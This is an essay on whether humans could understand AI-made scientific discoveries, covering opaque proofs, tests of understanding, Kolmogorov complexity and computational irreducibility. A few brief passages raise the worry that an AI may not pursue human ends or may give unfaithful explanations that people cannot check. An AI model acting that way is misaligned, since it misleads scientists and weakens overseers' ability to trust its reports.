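# Whether people could come to understand scientific discoveries made by AI

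## What it means for a discovery to be opaque, and for a person to understand it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it as roughly 17 million lines of computer code. A proof-checking program accepted the code within a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but the code came without a full explanation that a person could follow.

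A discovery is opaque when people have good reason to accept it but cannot explain it. Such discoveries existed before AI. Matthew Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over some 70 years while its mechanism remains partly unknown. Doctors know that metformin works and how to use it, which shows that people can have both kinds of knowledge without fully understanding why something works.

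De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of the history of mathematics, anyone who wanted to prove a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true. AI systems have weakened this link between proving a theorem and understanding it. Whether people could come to understand what these systems find depends on what exactly is opaque and on what counts as understanding.

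### Process and product

People may be unable to follow how a machine reached its result (opacity of process) or the result itself, such as a proof, law or design (opacity of product). Either can occur without the other.

Opacity of process comes mostly from neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in data as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces an output. During training, a program measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out which small change to each weight would shrink the error, makes those changes, and starts again. All of this is well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course often write the training procedure themselves.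 The finished network is opaque because people can print out all its weights but can't tell from them why it gives one answer rather than another.

Older discovery programs were not opaque in this way. BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues described in 1987, searched tables of measurements for ratios and products that stay constant and turned them into equations. A person could follow both the search and the equation. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) counts BACON among the founding systems of the field.

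An AI's discovery can be readable even when the process that produced it is opaque. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on text, have produced explicit formulas for scattering amplitudes, the quantities from which physicists compute the probability of each outcome of a particle collision. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) lists these formulas among AI's contributions to physics. Nobody can trace how a model arrived at such a formula through its weights, but this does little harm, because a physicist can test the formula where the answer is already known, try to derive it from the underlying theory, and use it like any other.

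GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, is opaque in both ways. It forecasts by statistical prediction from a mass of past data, with no explicit representation of how air moves, and systems of this type often beat the traditional programs that solve the physical equations. The network itself is the result, so there is no separate formula to study. The Riemann proof is also opaque in both ways because it is far too long, although its text is public and each line is readable.

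A product can be opaque even when people designed the process that made it and can describe that process. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, mentions satisfiability solvers, programs that decide whether a large logical formula can be made true. The solvers search using ordinary algorithms written by people, but some of their proofs are terabytes long.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what happens inside a neural network, while Carter's concern is whether people will understand its output. Complete success at interpretability might let people extract meteorological knowledge from GraphCast's weights, but it would not shorten the Riemann code.

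### Opaque to whom, and when

Most of this literature uses definitions that the philosopher Paul Humphreys developed with computer simulations in mind. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t when X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of the process. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) explains that an element is relevant if it bears on whether a scientist may base claims on the process. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* epistemically opaque to X when knowing all the relevant elements is "impossible, given the nature of X".

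Plain opacity is therefore relative to a person and a time, and study or better tools can end it. The definition of essential opacity doesn't mention a time. Most of the dispute over whether AI's discoveries will remain beyond human understanding is about which kind of opacity a given case has, and the answer depends a good deal on how strictly one reads the word "impossible". *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes Humphreys to mean practical impossibility, which results from the agent's limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, a faster computer or a better method could remove even essential opacity, and the word "nature" rules out less than it seems to.

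Humphreys later introduced a separate category for neural networks, representational opacity. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Ramón Alvarado and Humphreys. They observed that a network's internal representations can have features that match no familiar concept in language, and asked, without answering, whether some of these might be "permanently unknowable".

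These definitions cover only knowledge of a thing's elements, and a person can know every element without understanding the thing. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one reader would need about 16 years to read the proof's 17 million lines of code, and a hundred readers sharing the work would need two months. Taken literally, Humphreys's definition would then no longer count the proof as opaque to the group, even though the readers might still have no idea why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

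### Formal proof and Lean

Mathematicians publish their proofs in English or another natural language. These proofs skip steps that an expert can fill in, and they often contain small mistakes. A formal proof contains every definition, rule and inference from axioms to conclusion, written in a computer language so that a program can check it without understanding the ideas.

Lean is the most popular language for this. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, and mathematicians soon took it up. In 2021 they used it to confirm a difficult new proof at the request of the mathematician Peter Scholze, and since 2023 a nonprofit has maintained the language (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). The user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small piece of code called the kernel checks that each step follows from the logical rules.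 Because Lean has had bugs, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages. An error in one version is unlikely to recur in the others.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard has proposed for any machine-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the theorem as people ordinarily state it, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Good answers to all four provide about the strongest verification possible, but they don't explain why the theorem holds.

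Understanding has also helped mathematicians judge whether human proofs are correct. A formal version of an ordinary proof can be enormously long, and a single error invalidates it, so it is puzzling that mathematicians can judge a published proof correct. Avigad's answer is that their confidence comes from understanding the proof, not from checking it formally. Lean can provide the same confidence without anyone understanding the proof.

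### Tests of understanding

Avigad shows what the bypass leaves out with an old theorem: if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product 65 is 7² + 4². High-school algebra is enough for a proof. Call the numbers a² + b² and c² + d², multiply them, add and subtract 2abcd, and regroup:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

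Every step is correct, and yet the theorem still looks like a coincidence. Why should adding and subtracting 2abcd do the trick?

The second proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The conjugate of α = a + bi is a − bi, and their product is a² + b². This is the norm of α, written N(α), so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. Arithmetic works the same way if one swaps i for −i throughout, so the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, and it follows that N(αβ) = N(α)N(β). The product of two sums of two squares is therefore also a sum of two squares, which proves the theorem.

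Understanding the second proof equips a reader to do things that the first does not. For example, they will suspect, before calculating anything, that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form, because these numbers are the norms of a + b√−2. They are right. The numbers 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², for instance, have the product 33 = 1² + 2·4². Lean would accept either proof and has no way to rank them.

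Avigad generalises from cases like this. He holds that understanding a piece of mathematics means having the abilities needed to reason with it, such as justifying each step, seeing how someone could have found the proof, finding similar proofs, and recognising a new problem as an instance of an old theorem. He quotes Henri Poincaré, who remarked in 1908 that readers who have checked every step do not think they have understood if the order of the steps still seems to them a matter of "caprice". The account has a practical advantage, because abilities can be tested. It is also imprecise, because which abilities count varies with the subject and the person. Avigad accepts this because ordinary talk of understanding is imprecise in the same way.

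De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, offer a sharper criterion for scientific theories. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules explains why heating a gas in a sealed vessel raises its pressure. The molecules speed up, so they strike the walls harder and more often. Anyone who can reason like this understands the theory to some degree, even if they can't calculate the new pressure. The criterion is contextual because it depends on the skills that particular scientists have at a particular time. A theory that nobody finds intelligible in one decade may become intelligible in the next with no change to its equations, so this criterion is the natural starting point for anyone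 who thinks the opacity of AI's discoveries will pass.

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Mario Krenn and colleagues apply de Regt and Dieks's criterion for a scientist's understanding to machines, and add that a machine should be able to pass its understanding on to a human expert. In their proposed test, a human student learns a theory and its characteristic consequences from a teacher, who may be a person or a machine. A human referee then questions the student and the teacher separately. If the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations, the teacher counts as understanding the theory.

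Much earlier, in 1988, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, had sorted machine learning into three grades, the highest of which depends on how people perform. A *weak* learner uses data to do better on later data. A *strong* learner must also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. An *ultra-strong* learner must also teach people to use those symbols to perform better themselves. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues later specified that the people taught should do better than people who study the same data without the machine's help. On this scale, GraphCast is a weak learner and BACON, which prints equations, is a strong one. Showing that a system is ultra-strong takes an experiment with human subjects, and researchers have since run such experiments, in which the people taught have included chess grandmasters.

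Michie's grade can be measured without first settling what understanding is, but a recipe can meet it. A schoolchild who has learned to divide fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying performs better than one who hasn't, but may not know why the rule works. That child would fail De Regt and Dieks's criterion, which requires seeing consequences that no recipe covers, though this criterion suits whole theories better than single proofs or molecules. A sense of understanding strong enough to settle anything about AI's discoveries has to draw on both. A person who understands a result in this sense can explain why it holds, foresee what follows from it without working everything out, and apply it to a new case.

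### One person or a community

By these tests, few results in modern science are understood by any one person. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major result of twentieth-century algebra, fills thousands of journal pages by about a hundred authors. Mathematicians regard it as more or less understood because, for any given part, somebody can explain it.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, make this kind of shared understanding the aim of science. They note that group understanding is empty if no member has to grasp anything, so they require that human members understand the parts between them and that new members keep gaining the ability to do so. The community must also be able to explain its claims, challenge them and reject them if necessary, and to keep doing so without relying entirely on one AI system. They call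 a finding *verified* once it has passed the accepted checks, but *understood* only when members of the community can explain, defend and contest it.

This lets them answer the objection that scientists have always taken most things on trust. A physicist who relies on a chemist's result can ask the chemist about it, but there may be nobody who can answer questions about an AI's result. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge himself does not yet understand all the arguments in his proof. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours suffice for any map, is a milder case. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more cases than any human could survey, but they had designed the strategy themselves, and other people could understand both the strategy and the program.

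A community could come to understand AI's discoveries even if none of its members could do so individually. This is a weaker claim than defenders of the view that people could understand these discoveries sometimes seem to have in mind, and it is much easier to believe.

### Whether understanding is needed at all

The most direct loss from opacity is that a result becomes harder to extend. William Thurston, a leading geometer, thought that the unease over the four-colour theorem came from mathematicians' desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. Mathematicians reuse the ideas in a proof far more than the bare statement.

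It is also harder to know where an unexplained result stops working. Shalyt and colleagues recall that Euclid and Ptolemy described the path of light with some accuracy while holding mistaken beliefs about how vision works. Good predictions within the tested range did not expose the error. When a theory with explicit parts fails, scientists can identify the part that is wrong, but if a predictor has no such parts, engineers can only retrain it. Shalyt and colleagues add that such predictors are harder to supervise. Heidari and Mohseni likewise warn that an AI that has been accurate so far may not remain so in a new domain, and that it may not pursue human ends. A check that relies entirely on the system being examined provides little assurance.

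One objection, which Shalyt and colleagues raise as a caveat to their own position, is that insisting on human understanding would slow discovery down. Some AI discoveries may depend on new kinds of mathematics that AI systems can communicate to one another but cannot explain to people, and in that case waiting for people to catch up would cause delay with no benefit. Chess offers a precedent. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers, but by Carter's account a human partner had nothing left to add once DeepMind's AlphaZero appeared in 2017. In medicine, people could die if a cure arrives years late because funders wanted to understand the mechanism first.

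Heidari and Mohseni take that objection seriously, but their main reply is that a discovery can be used before it is explained. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without a complete account of how they work, and still prescribe lithium without one. A treatment that passes its trials can go to patients with the label "verified but not yet understood" while research on the mechanism continues. They concede that explaining what already works would still take money from the search for something new. Carter also opposes slowing down and wants systems built to explain AI's findings to people, but he overstates his case when he writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", since his own example, metformin, is widely prescribed although its mechanism is not fully understood.

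The case for using a result without understanding it is strongest where people can easily test the result in the conditions in which they will use it, as with a drug trial or tomorrow's weather. It weakens when those conditions differ from the test, as with a climate unlike anything in the training data, or when people must judge whether the AI system itself is trustworthy. It is also weak in pure mathematics. For decades, mathematicians proved theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, without having a proof of it. A bare certificate that the hypothesis is true makes those theorems unconditional but gives mathematicians little else to work with, because much of what they hoped to get from a proof was new methods.

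## The argument that any true principle can be learned

One response to opaque discoveries is that the opacity is bound to pass. A true principle has structure, people can learn structure, and so whatever looks incomprehensible today is only unfamiliar. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. A principle covers many cases, so stating it takes less space than listing the cases.
2. Some notation (a system of symbols or diagrams with rules for changing one expression into another) can express whatever is regular and finite.
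3. People can learn any such notation, given time, teaching and tools.
4. Using the notation fluently amounts to understanding the principle.

Therefore a true principle that looks incomprehensible is only unfamiliar.

The law of falling bodies is a good example. Without air, a stone dropped from rest falls 4.9t² metres in t seconds. This formula replaces an endless table (4.9 metres after one second, 19.6 after two, 44.1 after three), and a teenager who knows some algebra can learn it in an afternoon. Anyone used to it can see without calculating that a stone falls four times as far in twice the time. According to the argument, every true principle, including those found by machines, is like this one or could become like it.

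### Where the premises could fail

The first premise is plausible because a principle that covered only one case would hardly be a principle. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses a reason to expect many such principles in nature. In it, Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, argues that most natural things have a stable structure that has survived over time, which suggests a pattern that a neural network could learn. His main example is proteins. An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the right shape, learned from about 150,000 known structures and then predicted about 200 million more. It could not have done this unless proteins had a great deal in common.

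A generalisation with so many exceptions that it was as long as the list of its cases would count against the premise. An example would be a grammar for a language in which every verb was irregular. The bigger problem is that a rule can be much shorter than the list of its cases and still be too long to learn. Nobody could learn a rule that fills a million pages, even if the list would fill a billion. How far the truths about the world can be compressed is a separate question.

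The second premise is almost trivially true if a string of digits counts as notation. AlphaFold's weights are such a string, so whatever it has learned about proteins is already written down. But then the third premise is almost certainly false, because nobody can learn those weights the way a student learns algebra. If "notation" instead means something people can read and reason with, such as algebra or chemical formulas, then people can plausibly learn any notation, but it is no longer obvious that every regularity has one. The argument needs both premises to be true under the same sense of "notation", and this is probably its weakest point.

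The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience* lists three conditions for truly understanding the brain: knowledge about it must be finite, people must have access to that knowledge, and they must have the means to understand it. The article considers these conditions unlikely to be met. The first, at least, is less of an obstacle with AI discoveries than elsewhere in science, because any principle that a finite machine has already found must also be finite.

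Human intuition gives some reason to doubt that a readable notation always exists. Hassabis mentions Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who reached astonishing results without the intermediate steps and thought them divinely inspired. Hassabis calls such intuition implicit knowledge, which a person cannot consciously access or explain, and he thinks an AI system could in the limit model it. Even if it could, the model might be another network that nobody can read. However, mathematicians have since proved most of Ramanujan's formulas by ordinary means.

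Hassabis regards the brain as a biological approximation to a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any algorithm given unlimited time and memory. He argues that the brain could therefore, in theory, learn anything computable, especially with the help of tools that people build, though he grants that any finite system has limited time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch makes a related claim, that human minds are universal explainers.

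Unlimited time would also not guarantee understanding. Someone who worked through AlphaFold's arithmetic by hand would arrive at the shape of a protein but, like a reader of the Riemann code, might still be unable to explain the result. The comparison with a Turing machine shows at most that people could perform any computation, but the argument depends on their being able to understand it. For the same reason, there has to be a limit on what counts as a tool. A diagram can help a student see the next step, but a student who uses a program to take every step learns only how to run the program.

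A notation that a machine uses successfully, but that able people fail to learn even when taught well, would refute the third premise. Such a failure would be hard to recognise, because a defender of the premise could always blame the teaching or ask for more time. The premise is therefore testable only if it includes a time limit, such as ten years of full-time study.

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, suggested a more specific obstacle in 2011. Horgan's *The End of Insight* quotes him as saying that research on economies, brains and genes had come to deal with hundreds of billions of things, and that people are "just not very good at thinking about those kinds of numbers". Large numbers can't be the whole difficulty, though. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, but the molecular theory of gases is fairly easy to understand because the differences between individual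 molecules average out.

Small details in a genome often matter. AlphaMissense, a DeepMind system, predicts whether replacing one amino acid in a protein is likely to cause disease. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice president of science, gives it as an example of reading biology at a scale no person could (Kohli, 2026, *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*). If an outcome depends on thousands of such details, a principle that covers it may have to mention most of them.

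The fourth premise has some support from Avigad's view that understanding mathematics consists of abilities. But a person can use the formula for falling stones fluently without knowing why heavy and light stones fall alike, which takes Newton's theory to explain. In a 2013 Slate essay, Samuel Arbesman describes a possible counterexample. Eureqa, a program that searches data for equations, had rediscovered known laws of physics and also found equations that, in his words, "no one really understands". If he is right, people had equations in ordinary mathematical notation that they could calculate with but did not understand.

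The essay doesn't identify the equations or say how long anyone had tried to explain them, so they may have been unexplained only because they were new. Quantum mechanics is a better test, since physicists have used it fluently for a century and still disagree about what it means. A defender of the argument could reply that real fluency includes the ability to explain why a principle holds. That would save the fourth premise but make the third much harder to defend, because learning a notation would then require much more than learning its rules.

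### Some principles or all of them

People who accept the conclusion may be accepting any of three claims:

- People can understand some of the principles that machines find.
- For every principle, there are some people who could understand it with enough training.
- Any educated person could understand every principle.

There is good evidence that people can understand some discoveries made by AI. AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, uses language models to write programs, scores the programs automatically and keeps improving the best. Kohli reports that on more than 50 open problems in mathematics it matched the best known solution in 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. Its solutions are readable programs, so mathematicians can inspect and build on them. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) report that their system Denario,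 a team of cooperating AI agents, identified on its own the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of "ghosts", defects that make a theory unphysical. Physicists have long reasoned with symmetries, so the answer was in terms they already knew.

Such cases could not show that people can understand every principle, however many there were, and these are not a fair sample. AlphaEvolve produces readable programs because its designers made it search among programs, and Denario found symmetries because physicists had asked it for them. We can learn little from either case about what a system would find if nobody confined it to forms that people can read. Even when a program is readable, a mathematician may be unable to say why its solution is better than the alternatives.

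The history of science gives this argument only limited support. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) writes that scientists have ignored or misunderstood discoveries when their concepts were not ready for them, and gives Mendel's laws of inheritance as an example. Gregor Mendel published the laws in 1866, biologists took little notice until 1900, and schoolchildren now learn his ratios, as the argument would predict. But a person discovered these laws, so at least one person could already understand them. The same is true of nearly every principle known before computers, but a principle discovered by a machine has no such guarantee. The historical record also has a selection bias, because it contains little about ideas that people tried to understand and gave up on.

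Even if experts could master every principle, it would not follow that any educated person could. A physicist who can use the equations of general relativity has had years of training and was probably good at mathematics to begin with, and most educated people have neither advantage. The claim about experts is also weaker if the understanding can be divided among the members of a community.

Neither Hassabis nor Kohli, the two optimists from DeepMind, claims that people will understand everything AI discovers. Hassabis comes closest when he says that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, but he does not promise that AI will explain its discoveries. Kohli expects AI to deliver dozens of breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel Prize within five years, but allows that it may offer insights that "resist easy explanation or even human comprehension". In that case, he writes, the scientist's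 task will shift from interpreting what AI finds to understanding why it matters and acting on it responsibly. But judging why a finding matters seems to require interpreting it at least a little.

### What counts as a principle

A defender can also protect the claim that people can learn every principle by defining "principle" narrowly, as a rule compact enough for a person to use in explaining many cases. Anything people could not learn then doesn't count as a principle. This makes the claim true by definition, so it no longer helps predict whether people will understand what machines find.

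Hassabis used AlphaFold's success as evidence that nature has structure that can be learned. But Noema's *The Death Of The Scientist* notes that AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without explaining the underlying physics or the path by which the protein folds. A defender of the argument might say that AlphaFold has therefore found only correlations, not a principle, and that there is nothing in it to understand. That may be so, but the defender can't then also count those correlations as principles when arguing that the world is orderly.

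The argument is easier to defend in the case of GNoME, a DeepMind network that predicts which crystals are stable. Kohli says it proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. He adds that scientists understand the laws of quantum chemistry well, but simulating them takes a great deal of computation, and GNoME learned to approximate the results. A defender can fairly say that people already understand the principle and that the 380,000 materials are only its consequences. But a chemist may want to know why one compound holds together while a similar one falls apart. An answer would have to be more specific than the general laws but more general than the list of materials, and there may be no compact rule at that level.

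A fairer definition of "principle" is any finite rule that yields many true results and is shorter than a list of them, whether or not a person can read it. Under that definition, the claim that people can learn every principle is worth arguing about but much less certain.

### The doubters

Most of the doubters accept that people will understand some of what machines find. Arbesman asks readers to imagine one paper showing that A implies B and another showing that B implies C. If nobody has read both, a program that connects them has made a discovery, and people will understand it as soon as they see it. They missed it only because the literature is so large.

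Arbesman thinks that other truths may be beyond people even when a machine presents them, and he sees a hint of this in the many differential equations that have no exact solution. This is weak evidence, because astronomers can explain a great deal about how planets and moons move even though no simple formula gives the motion of three bodies that attract one another. He expects incomprehensible science to arrive only "in certain places and small bits at a time". He would use it, and would keep looking for versions of computer proofs that people can follow.

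Strogatz is gloomier, writing in the 2006 essay from which Horgan took his title that mathematicians were becoming "less and less able to understand why" their results are true, as proofs came to depend on enormous computer calculations. He expected the same to happen in physics and later in biology and the social sciences. In *WHO CARES ABOUT FIREFLIES?*, he similarly complains that computer simulations display "stunning phenomena" but seldom bring insight.

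In 2018, after AlphaZero had decisively beaten the best chess program, he suggested that people might program machines to explain their reasoning, which would begin "a new era of insight". But he predicted that the machines would eventually get so far ahead that people could only look on in confusion. The four premises roughly imply the hopeful part of this prediction. The gloomy part requires more than the assumption that machines will keep improving, because a machine that is better at mathematics might also be better at teaching it.

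David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, wrote in 2020 of a schism between the human mind and machines. Mind Matters (2020) quotes him describing machines with "astonishing predictive power" whose inner workings are "radically opaque". The worry is mainly that people cannot see how such a machine reaches its predictions, and GraphCast is a clear example of one. Krakauer does not regard the split as final. The Santa Fe Institute quotes him as saying that the most successful knowledge in future will "harmonize" human understanding with what the machines produce.

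In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), Emmanuel Jeannot, a researcher at the French institute Inria, worries that scientists may end up with theories "that no human mind can truly comprehend", which predict correctly but are built on intermediate concepts that no person chose. He supports this with an analogy to chess, where even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain an engine's move. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because an engine may choose a move after examining a huge number of continuations, in which case there may be no principle behind the move for anyone to learn.

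Jeannot's stronger point is that if people need AI to explain a theory as well as to produce it, they may have no independent way to tell whether the explanation is faithful. A student could become fluent in a simplified version and never find out what it left out.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, adds that a genuine insight from a future system might look like a hallucination to the scientists who receive it. The four-premise argument starts with a principle already known to be true, but scientists won't have that assurance, and few of them will spend years learning a strange theory that may be wrong. A formal proof or a run of successful predictions can show that the theory is worth the effort, though not whether people will succeed in understanding it.

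How strange such theories would be may depend on how the systems learn. Jimenez and colleagues write that language models encode human writing efficiently by reconstructing concepts that people recognise as their own. Jedlička cites other recent work in which AI systems developed abstract concepts that people did not immediately understand. Both can be true, because a model trained on human writing is more likely to use human concepts than one trained on protein structures. Jimenez and colleagues conclude that someone will have to put machine discoveries into "a vocabulary that human scientists can recognize, understand, and value". They present this as a challenge and don't claim that it can always be met.

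The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a future in which people can only partly follow scientific research. His story, published in *Nature*, takes the form of an editorial written 25 years after the journal last received a report of original research. Genetically altered "metahumans" now do the research and share it by direct transfer between brains. Ordinary people can't receive the transfers, because the necessary gene therapy has to be done before an embryo's brain begins to form. Journals print translations into human language, but these puzzle even the most brilliant readers. Human scientists have therefore turned to deciphering metahuman papers and taking metahuman devices apart to find the physical principles behind them. In the story, experiments have recently confirmed one team's interpretation of some genetics papers.

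In the story, the papers on genetics were ten years old by the time people deciphered them, and metahuman science had moved on. The story is not evidence, but the four premises do not rule out the possibility it describes. Even if people could eventually learn every principle, they might learn them more slowly than new ones are discovered.

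## Whether every truth has a short explanation

The argument that people can learn any true principle assumes that a principle is shorter to state than its cases. *Kolmogorov complexity* is an exact measure of how short a description can be. Any data can be written as a string x of 0s and 1s, and its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, however long x is, because you can add a translator to the program.

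Some very long strings can be produced by very short programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on. A tower of six 2s has more binary digits than the universe has atoms, but a program of a line or two would print it, given enough time and memory.

Most strings hardly shrink at all, and simple counting proves it. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by more than k bits, we need a program of fewer than n − k bits, and the number of such programs is

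1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ strings of n bits can be printed by a program more than k bits shorter than the string. Among files of a million bits, for example, fewer than one in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits, and a ten-bit saving on a file that size is negligible.

The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, and nobody could explain it except by reading it out. If the truths of science were like that, nearly all of them would lack a short explanation.

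Nobody would call a list of coin tosses a principle. Scientists look for regularities, which by definition allow a shorter description, but even that description can be too long to learn. We can't use the counting argument to estimate how many of the truths people care about have a rule they could hold in mind, because those truths are not a random sample of strings.

Proving that no short description exists is also very hard. *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that although the overwhelming majority of strings are incompressible, mathematicians can prove this for only finitely many of them. A short program could search through all proofs until it found one showing that some string has no description shorter than a billion bits, and then print that string. If such a proof existed, the program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than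 a billion bits, which would contradict the proof. So no such proof exists, at least in a sound system of axioms. Failure to find a short account of a result may therefore be evidence that none exists, but it is hardly ever proof.

### Short rules with long consequences

Even a short description may explain little. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a short program could in principle find the best move in any position by trying every continuation. That program would completely describe perfect play, but running it would take far longer than the age of the universe, and no one could learn from reading it why a particular move is best.

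In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure of this gap. The *logical depth* of a string is, roughly, the time that the shortest program needs to print it. His full definition also allows slightly longer programs, so that a trivial saving in length doesn't distort the result. A million zeros are shallow because a tiny program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because the shortest program contains the tosses and copies them out. A table of perfect chess moves is probably deep, because the short program that produces it runs for an extremely long time.

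Depth matters because understanding includes foreseeing consequences without working everything out. A deep string can have a short description that takes a very long time to use or a long one that is quick to use, but none that is both short and quick. The laws of quantum chemistry may similarly be a short but slow description of the 380,000 crystals that GNoME predicted to be stable.

In related work, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find out what it will do faster than by going through its steps. His favourite examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and all the cells change at once. A fixed rule sets each cell's new value based only on its current value and those of its two neighbours.

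Take two such rules. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Rule 30 has two conditions: the left neighbour is 1, and at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of these conditions holds. Starting from a single 1, the rows are:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
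| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

For example, under rule 30 the middle cell and both its neighbours are 1 at step 1, so both conditions hold and the middle cell is 0 at step 2.

Rule 90 has a shortcut. At steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and every later power of two, the row contains just two 1s, each as many places from the middle as there have been steps, so a person can write down row 1,024 without the rows before it. Under rule 30, the middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no obvious pattern. Someone who knows the rule completely can still predict almost nothing about that column without working through the steps. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about the column, including whether a shortcut exists.

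Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues that irreducibility will prevent anyone, with or without AI, from ever completely solving science. He relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, an unproven hypothesis which implies that a person or AI making a prediction is computationally no more sophisticated than the system they want to predict. He also trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then showed it the first half of each pattern and had it predict the rest. It mostly succeeded where the pattern was simple, but got complicated regions only vaguely right. The failure of one fairly small network is weak evidence that no shortcut exists.

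He may be right about irreducibility, but he also thinks that every irreducible process has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that people can predict with little work. He thinks science mostly stays inside these pockets. In Rule 30, for example, the pattern always begins with 110 on its left edge from step 2 onwards, and a reader can prove this from the rule in a few lines.

Irreducibility would limit machines as much as people. An AI could report the millionth cell of the middle column by going through the steps quickly, but it would have no explanation to pass on. Likewise, people may lack an explanation for some opaque discoveries because there isn't one.

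### Proofs that shrink in a stronger system

A proof may be long only because the axioms are weak. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that some theorems with enormous proofs in one system have short proofs in a stronger one. This is his *speed-up theorem*, and a strange sentence illustrates it:

*No proof of this sentence in ordinary arithmetic has fewer than a googolplex of symbols.*

Consider the sentence "This sentence has no proof in arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex of symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If such a short proof existed, the sentence would be false, and checking the proof would give a proof in arithmetic that the sentence is false. Arithmetic would then prove both the sentence and its denial, so if arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. Arithmetic can also prove the sentence, by checking that no string of fewer than a googolplex of symbols is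 a proof of it, but nobody could ever write that proof out. If we add the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, the argument in this paragraph becomes a short proof.

Gödel's kind of sentence is artificial, but the logician George Boolos found a more natural example. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues tested it on computers in *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022). Boolos takes a function f that grows so fast that f(5, 5) is larger than the number of atoms in the universe. He assumes that some property holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for a number, it holds for the next. The task is to prove that it holds for f(5, 5).

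That looks obvious, but in first-order logic, which can generalise about objects but not properties, the direct proof goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on up to f(5, 5). Boolos showed that no proof without lemmas is much shorter. Second-order logic can also generalise about properties. This lets one call a property "inductive" if it holds of 1 and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next. After proving a few facts about all inductive properties, one can finish the proof in about a page.

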